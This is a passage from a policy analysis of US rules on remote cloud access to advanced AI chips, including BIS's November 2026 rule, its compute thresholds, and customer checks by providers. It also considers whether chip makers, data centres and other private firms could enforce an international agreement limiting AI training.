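A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, as Megaspeed's customers could, does not need to smuggle anything. The chips stay where the exporter lawfully installed them, so a customs officer or site inspector would see nothing wrong.

A rental can also begin, or pass to a new customer, after every check on the hardware is complete. A Malaysian data centre might serve local banks in its first year and a Chinese AI developer in its second. But if a cloud company knows which account to close, it can do so within minutes, whereas a distributor cannot recall a server from Shenzhen.

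Intermediaries make that harder to know. Suppose Larch Compute is honest this time and keeps its servers in a Malaysian landlord's building. A reseller in Singapore rents 1,000 of Larch's chips and sublets them to a software company in Dubai, which uses them to train a model for a developer in Hangzhou. The landlord, Larch and the reseller can each truthfully say that their own customer is not Chinese, and only the software company knows who will get the model.

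### Earlier proposals

For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS required licences for advanced chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but did not expressly mention rentals.

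The same month, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed bank-style customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would identify customers whose computing power exceeded a threshold, keep records and report high-risk ones to the US government, which would adjust the threshold as AI advanced. Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than limiting chip sales, because a provider can control how much computing power each customer gets and suspend it at any time.

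In January 2024 BIS proposed a similar rule. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. President Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, on which the training reports depended.

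*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes a broader role for providers, in which they would secure AI systems, keep records for regulators, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. American rules now give data centres some of these record-keeping and enforcement duties, but require little verification of what customers run.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but the bill has not become law. That month BIS made customer checks a condition of some chip exports to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register, the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

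### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power) to or for certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or about 20 other places under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. BIS will consider applications case by case.

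The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre starts serving such companies above the threshold, BIS counts the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The operator is responsible even if someone else imported the chips.

The words "to or for" extend the rule to indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), they cover a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for, or supplies them to, a company headquartered in one. The Dubai company's work for Hangzhou would therefore count if it used enough computing power, so Larch would have to learn about a contract two steps away from its own.

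BIS expects exporters to collect information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. This reverses the usual incentive to ask few questions. But the presumption depends on missing information, and a data centre deceived by its reseller can give answers that are complete but false.

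Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule does not settle what happens to an operator that applies in time but receives no licence. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had told genuine data-centre operators earlier in 2026 that, until further notice, they need not stop using installed chips.

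A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents and the number of chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). The exemption does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company could import chips into Malaysia without the new country licence but would still need permission to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

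The new control does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) concludes that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from those data centres. The 2024 proposal would have covered the American providers that this rule leaves out.

BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. BIS now says that its October 2023 rule has always covered data centres where a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advises firms that broke this older requirement to report themselves. Morrison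 Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion must decide whether to report conduct it had good reason to think was lawful.

### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide at most 757 H100s to restricted companies without crossing it.

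| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These figures come from the National Law Review's estimates. If Larch's 4,000 chips were H100s, they would amount to about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

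The threshold is low compared with what training the largest models requires. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which Biden's AI order required developers to report a model. BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, for which a smaller cluster is useful.

The older 50 percent test and the new threshold can produce different results for the same customer. The table shows a hypothetical data centre that has only H100s and rents some of them to one Chinese company.

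| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to the company | Share | TPP | Over 50 percent? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 4.7 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 700 | 35% | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No | Yes |

Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* in Tom's Hardware. That instruction fits the older test, but a data centre with 10,000 H100s could follow it and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold.

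Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among their own connected sites. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a single system, even if the link is only digital. But a customer can still divide its orders among unrelated providers. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of three such providers, it would have 2,100 chips, or 33 million TPP, and no provider would exceed the threshold of 12 million. Training one model across three separate clusters would be slow and awkward, but the company could easily use them to run copies of a finished model.

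Egan and Heim's scheme might have caught this, because the government would have received reports from all three providers. Under the November rule, exporters keep information about customer checks in case BIS asks for it, and no office routinely adds up what one customer rents from different providers.

Lawyers also differ on how the threshold applies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) applies it to each restricted company separately, while WilmerHale's summary seems to apply it to all such companies combined. If WilmerHale is right, ten unconnected Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit.

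### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without opening the customer's files. Heim and co-authors argue that providers mostly already have the information they need to distinguish large-scale training from other work and to estimate how much computing it used.

| What the provider observes | What it suggests | What it leaves uncertain |
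|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership documents | Who signed the contract | Who will receive the model |
| Billing | Who pays, and whether the customer could plausibly afford the work | Where the payer got the money |
| Chip-hours | The most computing a job could have used | How efficiently the chips ran |
| Cluster size | Whether the customer could train a large model | Whether it is doing so |
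| Network patterns | Training, if many chips exchange data constantly for weeks; use of a finished model, if requests from outside rise and fall during the day | What the model is for |

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer used by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time in seconds and the share of peak speed the chips reached. If a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 60 days and they run at 40 percent of peak speed, the total is about 8 × 10^24 operations. If the provider knows only that the share was between 20 and 50 percent, the estimate ranges from 4 × 10^24 to 10^25, which is still precise enough to tell a large training run from a small one.

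A data-centre landlord that provides only space and electricity sees how much power the servers draw, but may know nothing about the traffic between the chips. The company that owns the servers can see much more, unless it rents out whole machines and leaves the customer to manage them.

None of these measurements identifies who benefits. A training run for the Hangzhou developer looks the same as one for a hospital in Dubai. The measurements are more useful when they conflict with what the customer has said, such as when a customer that claims to be a three-person start-up spends $20 million on a single job.

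The rule's main exemption depends on this kind of comparison. It covers computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users, but not systems that generate new content. The supplier must report the arrangement and the checks it performed to BIS. A customer could at first run only a recommender, then later train a chatbot on the same chips. The provider would miss the change if it looked only at the contract, but network patterns might give it a reason to ask.

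### Privacy, cost and refused customers

Usage records are less intrusive than the data itself, but they are still sensitive. A competitor could use them to work out when an AI company was about to finish a new model. A European data centre might also hesitate to give an American exporter a list of its customers and their owners, and under the November rule it might not get the chips as a result.

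Providers can more easily afford to check large customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s would bring in about $13 million a year, so even a $50,000 investigation would be a small expense. The bigger danger, as with banks and chip sellers, is that the provider accepts a weak explanation to keep the revenue. The threat of future export restrictions discourages this, at least among operators that need each new generation of chips, but it has less effect on an operator that already has all the chips it plans to buy.

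Small customers with slight Chinese links are likely to fare worse. A Chinese start-up that wants one server with eight H100s needs about 1 percent of the threshold, so the rule does not require a licence for that rental alone. But Katten advises operators to prohibit use by restricted-country companies in their contracts and mentions no minimum amount, so a provider that follows this advice will refuse the start-up.

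A Singaporean company with a minority Chinese investor may have similar trouble. Even if its headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore, which would put it outside the licence requirement, the customer checks must still cover indirect Chinese ownership or control. A data centre may prefer to refuse a customer that it must keep explaining to its chip supplier. Nobody has yet measured such refusals under this rule, but American suppliers lost unlisted Chinese customers after earlier listings, and the incentives here are much the same.

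Some refused customers will go elsewhere. They could rent Chinese-made chips from a Chinese provider, use a data centre in the United States, or look for a foreign operator that asks few questions. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. That gives governments a reason to supervise their data centres, but could also lead cautious ones to discourage lawful Chinese business.

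### First reactions, and whether the checks work

Most of the published responses to the rule so far come from law firms, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS their comments. BIS (2026) announced that the US Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed, though BIS will still have to process the licences.

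Malaysia had begun to act before the rule appeared. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two figures. If Larch's 500 servers, which need about 5 megawatts at full load, drew only 1 megawatt, many would probably be idle or missing. Officials could not tell from the power use who was using the rest.

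No one seems to have published a test of how often cloud providers' customer checks detect a false customer. The earlier experiments with shell companies and banks are discouraging. Cloud providers might do better with large customers, since they have more money at stake and can watch the work as it happens.

A useful test would have to continue after the account opens. With a regulator's permission, researchers could rent 100 chips for an invented local start-up, increase the order to 800 after a few months, and then let a partner posing as a Chinese developer take over the work. If the provider checked the start-up carefully on the first day but missed the later changes, better identity documents would help little.

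## Could private gatekeepers reliably enforce an international AI agreement?

American chip and cloud rules mostly restrict companies because of where they are based. An agreement to limit AI development would instead restrict an activity, such as training a model above a certain size, and would bind American developers as well as Chinese ones. Data centre operators would then have to find out what their customers were using the chips for, and where those customers were based would matter much less.

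### What the proposals would require of firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries that meet minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. National regulators would still supervise most firms. Certified countries could refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries or import goods whose supply chains use AI from those countries. The model borrows from FATF and the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping.

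In one version of the standards, each country would license developers that train models with more than about 10^24 operations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. It would also have to account for every chip it bought and report customers who were training the most advanced models. The scheme would not cover military and intelligence projects.

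*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would rule out training runs as large as that of DeepSeek-V3, an existing model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues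 acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

The table shows what each proposal would mean for firms. The entries for banks and carriers are inferences from the proposed trade rules and sanctions.

| Firm | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Refuse exports to uncertified countries | Produce only in monitored plants, open their sales records, ship only with approval |
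| Cloud firms and data centres | Hold a licence, refuse unlicensed developers, report advanced training | Register their chips, admit inspectors, run only permitted work |
| Banks | Refuse to finance forbidden trade | Apply any sanctions on violators |
| Carriers | Check that the destination is certified | Carry chips only on approved transfers |

In 2026 Congress worked on bills that would create parts of such a system, though for American purposes. The Chip Security Act would make exported AI chips traceable. The MATCH Act, as introduced in April, would give allies 150 days to adopt American-style controls on chipmaking equipment before the United States imposed its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The MATCH Act's approach resembles conditional market access, except that the United States alone would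 set the conditions.

The MIRI draft would also change what a gatekeeper looks for. A blacklist lets a sale to Larch Compute, the invented front company, go ahead by default. The draft instead requires approval for every transfer of AI chips, with at least 14 days' notice, and allows large groups of chips to go only to declared sites. A clean record would not be enough for Larch to get its 4,000 chips. It would have to corrupt the approval process or buy in lots too small to count, which at 16 chips each would take 250 purchases. Distributors would then have to notice that many small buyers were one large one, much as banks look for people who split up cash deposits.

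### The case for using private firms

Unusually few companies make AI hardware. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one type of machine needed to produce the chips. A handful of firms could therefore record nearly every new advanced chip at the factory, well before it reached distributors, who have to judge unfamiliar buyers by their paperwork.

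Large facilities are also hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. The electricity supplier could be a useful gatekeeper, although discussions of export control seldom mention it. It can easily detect an unexplained load, and a large data centre would struggle to find another supplier.

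Firms also have staff and records in place. A new international agency would need years to learn what chip makers know about their products or what cloud providers know about how customers normally use their services. If an agreement had to start quickly, governments would have little choice but to begin with the firms' records.

### The case against

An agreement that stopped the largest training runs would reduce demand for the chips used for them. Chip makers would be enforcing the agreement against some of their best customers, and the refusal rule predicts that firms will be lenient with such customers. They would also have a reason to lobby for weaker rules. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing The New York Times, reports that Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding its trade-compliance team. Lobbying is legal, and some of the rules Nvidia opposed may have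 been bad. But governments should be cautious about letting a company with this much at stake decide whether its own customers are breaking an agreement.

Rival states also have their own suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export curbs give the Chinese market to Huawei. This is a fair objection to controls imposed by one country, but a joint agreement would require China to restrict Huawei too. Washington would then depend on records kept by a Chinese company under Chinese supervision, and Beijing would have the same worry about Nvidia. Neither government is likely to accept such records as proof of compliance.

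Refusing new sales does not remove the chips that buyers already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. This stock will matter less with time, because chip makers can withhold repairs and most AI chips wear out or become obsolete within several years. In the meantime, it could support a secret project even if gatekeepers stopped all new sales.

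Finally, today's lists follow the interests of the governments that write them. President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China followed months of lobbying by Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A Malaysian data centre trying to follow American policy could reasonably be unsure which list to follow.

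A jointly written list would be more credible, but harder to change. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, makes new decisions only by consensus. The two countries could probably agree to act against a smuggler in a third country, but neither would readily agree to act against its own leading laboratory.

### Three checks and 20 attempts

Suppose a company called Larch wants 100 H100s for an undeclared site. The distributor checks who owns Larch, the bank checks where its money comes from, and the carrier checks the delivery address. Suppose also that each check stops 60 percent of false buyers.

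If the checks are independent, 6.4 percent of attempts (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all three. But all three firms may buy their information from the same database. If that database wrongly lists Larch as an established local company, the distributor, the bank and the carrier may all make the same mistake, and up to 40 percent of attempts could get through.

A smuggler can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 93.6 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.936^20, or about 73 percent.

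| | Independent checks | Same faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Up to 40% |
| At least one of 20 succeeds | 73% | Up to 99.99% |
| Average successes in 20 attempts | 1.3 | Up to 8 |

A fourth check of the same kind would help if it were independent of the other three, but it might be easier to make failed attempts riskier for the smuggler. If firms keep the same three imperfect checks but report each refusal, and each report has a one in five chance of exposing the whole network, the smuggler's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 25 percent, however many attempts it plans. If a distributor just stops answering Larch's emails, as many company service providers did in the shell-company experiment, the smuggler can try again.

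Extra checks also turn away more honest buyers. If each firm wrongly refuses 10 percent of them, three firms checking independently would together refuse 27 percent. Universities would probably suffer most under the MIRI draft, because three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed its limit of 16 H100s. A cautious distributor might refuse to sell a laboratory its second server, although two would be within the limit.

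### How much leakage is tolerable?

If each of Larch's 20 attempts to get 100 chips has a 6.4 percent chance of success, Larch would get 128 chips on average. Whether that matters depends on how much computing power a violation needs. The table uses the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, half of an H100's peak for 8-bit numbers. Its figures also depend on the chips working well together, which smuggled ones might not.

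| H100s obtained | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 128 | 3 months | 25 years |
| 800 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 4,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

If only runs of 10^26 operations were dangerous, an agreement could still work despite many leaks of 128 chips, as long as nobody gathered the chips in one place, and the firms' checks might be good enough. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, someone with 128 leaked chips could break the agreement in three months. Even Larch's 4,000 chips would need most of a year to complete the larger run, which would give inspectors time to find them, but they could complete the smaller one in three days.

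Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations required falls to a third of its previous level each year. After three years at that rate, 16 H100s could do in 27 days what would take them two years now. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, because otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Chip makers and carriers cannot do much to enforce limits on research, since a better training method can spread without a shipment or an export licence.

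Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether authorities could find a cluster of 1,000 H100s, and that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as 16 American homes. Private gatekeepers therefore look most capable when a violation needs tens of thousands of chips, and much less capable at the limits that MIRI considers safe.

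### Can a chip show where it is?

A server can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies, once the chip has proved its identity with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai, more than 3,500 kilometres away, would take at least 35 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the replies to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

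Nvidia's version, now called Fleet Intelligence, is less exact. The company told Reuters in December 2025 that timing would locate a chip about as well as other internet services can, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. Customers install the software themselves, and Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, whose identity is easier to verify than that of older chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* asks how Nvidia could fail to notice diverted chips if it can estimate their location. Nvidia may miss them because smugglers do not install the software.

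Nvidia's location requirement of November 2026 covers only "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States, although some early accounts said it covered all foreign buyers. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports, and the Commerce Department will be able to use the location data in audits. Those processors equal only about a ninth of the number of chips the department had approved for Chinese buyers by May. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply.

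The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, in a version that would also make chip makers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. The latest version directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The two options could differ greatly, because an inventory may be just another document that the customer fills in.

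Tracking software would be considerably better than an end-user statement, partly because it does not depend on a salesman's willingness to ask awkward questions. But a smuggler can disconnect the chips, and the maker's records would then show that they had stopped reporting but not where they were. Honest customers also move machines and lose connections. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips were offline for innocent reasons at any moment, 100 stolen chips would be hard to pick out from those 1,000.

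A government could attempt more than a smuggler could. For example, it might extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer the server from a computer in the permitted country. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand such attacks. They cite a 2024 estimate that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, and say that little progress had been made by late 2025.

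The draft agreement also mentions remote controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips. Nvidia says its chips have no such "kill switch". China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company over possible backdoors, so Beijing is unlikely to accept a switch that only Americans control. Beijing might accept a switch that needed both governments' consent, but then neither government could use it against the other.

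### What inspectors add

Location data cannot show what a chip is computing. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve, in writing and on site, any training run above 10^22 operations. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, or repeat part of a declared job to check that it matched its description. Data centres that run finished models might be limited to slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster ones.

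| Check | What it can establish | How a violator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | What the buyer claimed | Lie |
| Location software | Which country a connected chip is in | Disconnect the chip or steal its key |
| State inspection | Whether the chips are there and what they are running | Use a site that the inspectors do not know about |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides a precedent for inspection on this scale. It monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, the agency's former head, compared its work to the regular inspection of lifts. A chip maker's inspection of its best customer would be less reassuring, as would a lift inspection by the building's owner, because neither inspector is independent.

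Undeclared sites are a harder problem. The draft lets countries request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but no more than 20 times a year in any one country. If there were one secret data centre and 500 plausible hiding places, 20 random inspections would have a 4 percent chance of finding it. If sales records, electricity data and tips cut the list to 40 places, the chance would rise to 50 percent. Private firms may contribute more by providing such records than by stopping sales.

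Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one at home. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could respond with its own intelligence services, but the default still favours the suspected country. The draft does the opposite for training runs, which may not start until both sides have agreed. An agreement would be more robust if inspections went ahead unless both governments objected.

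### Would a FATF for AI spread?

An AI body could begin much as FATF did, with a small group of governments that control something other countries need. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others control the supply of advanced chips even more tightly than FATF's founders controlled banking. Countries that only buy chips would have a strong reason to seek certification. Trager and colleagues suggest that the body could monitor firms for governments that cannot afford to do it themselves.

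But chip suppliers have less lasting power over their customers than banks do. A bank needs its correspondent bank every day, while a country that has already bought 100,000 chips can keep using them for years after it loses its certificate. Rented computing power is more like banking, because a provider can cut it off at once.

Market pressure would also work differently. Foreign banks avoid grey-listed countries partly to protect themselves. A chip maker has no such reason to avoid a country with lax AI rules, and that country might be an excellent customer. Governments would have to back certification with firm export bans and punish companies that broke them.

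The proposed import ban looks weaker because a customs officer cannot tell whether a foreign firm used an uncertified AI model to design a toaster. Importers would have to rely on the manufacturer's word. Nervous importers might instead stop buying from entire countries, which would recreate de-risking in ordinary trade. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical products.

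The greatest difference is that FATF's founding governments did not have to give up an industry in which they were competing, while in AI the United States and China would have to accept the most important limits. Trager and colleagues observe that the major powers' interests diverge more in AI regulation than in atomic power or aviation, and that a state might use inspections to learn about a rival's best firms. They would make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification, so that no government had to volunteer to punish another. They also concede that if a key market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

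Slow evaluation would also be a problem. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a threshold set at the start of an evaluation round as long as FATF's, nearly six years, would be about 700 times too high by the end.

A FATF-style body could plausibly get many countries to license data centres and control chip exports. FATF's record suggests that passing the laws would be easier than making them work. Partial compliance would still be useful if the aim were to raise general standards of AI safety. But Scher and colleagues want to prevent something they believe must not happen even once, and such a body could not guarantee that it never would.

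### Which tasks belong to firms?

Firms see orders before any official does, so they are well placed to detect odd ones. They can also delay a shipment without much harm, and keep records of serial numbers, customers and computing use. These tasks use information that firms already have, and mistakes are usually correctable. Defenders of private enforcement are right that governments would struggle to do this work themselves.

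A secret state project would defeat most private enforcement. A government that wanted to break the agreement could buy from its own chip makers and order its banks and carriers to cooperate. Firms' records might still expose chips bought abroad before the project began, but only another state's inspectors or intelligence services could uncover the rest of the project.

Even in ordinary cases, managers may overrule the staff who notice a violation, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro. Governments can encourage those employees to report to them instead. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines and protect them from dismissal, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it at the time. For a fine the size of the $252 million Applied Materials agreed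 to pay, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million, which might persuade an employee to risk their career. The MIRI draft goes further and offers asylum to people who report their own government.

Public bodies should continue to decide what counts as a violation, inspect suspected sites and punish offenders. A company can close an account, but it has no right to search a rival's building. A company's suspicion alone should also not be enough to shut an honest laboratory out of the market permanently.

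The draft's notice period suggests how the two could work together. A distributor with doubts about Larch would hold the order and send its reasons to the authority, which would have to approve or refuse the sale within 14 days. The distributor would face no penalty for reporting in good faith or for shipping after approval. The process would delay Larch's order by up to two weeks if the company were honest, and if it were a front, the next supplier it approached would know about the refusal.
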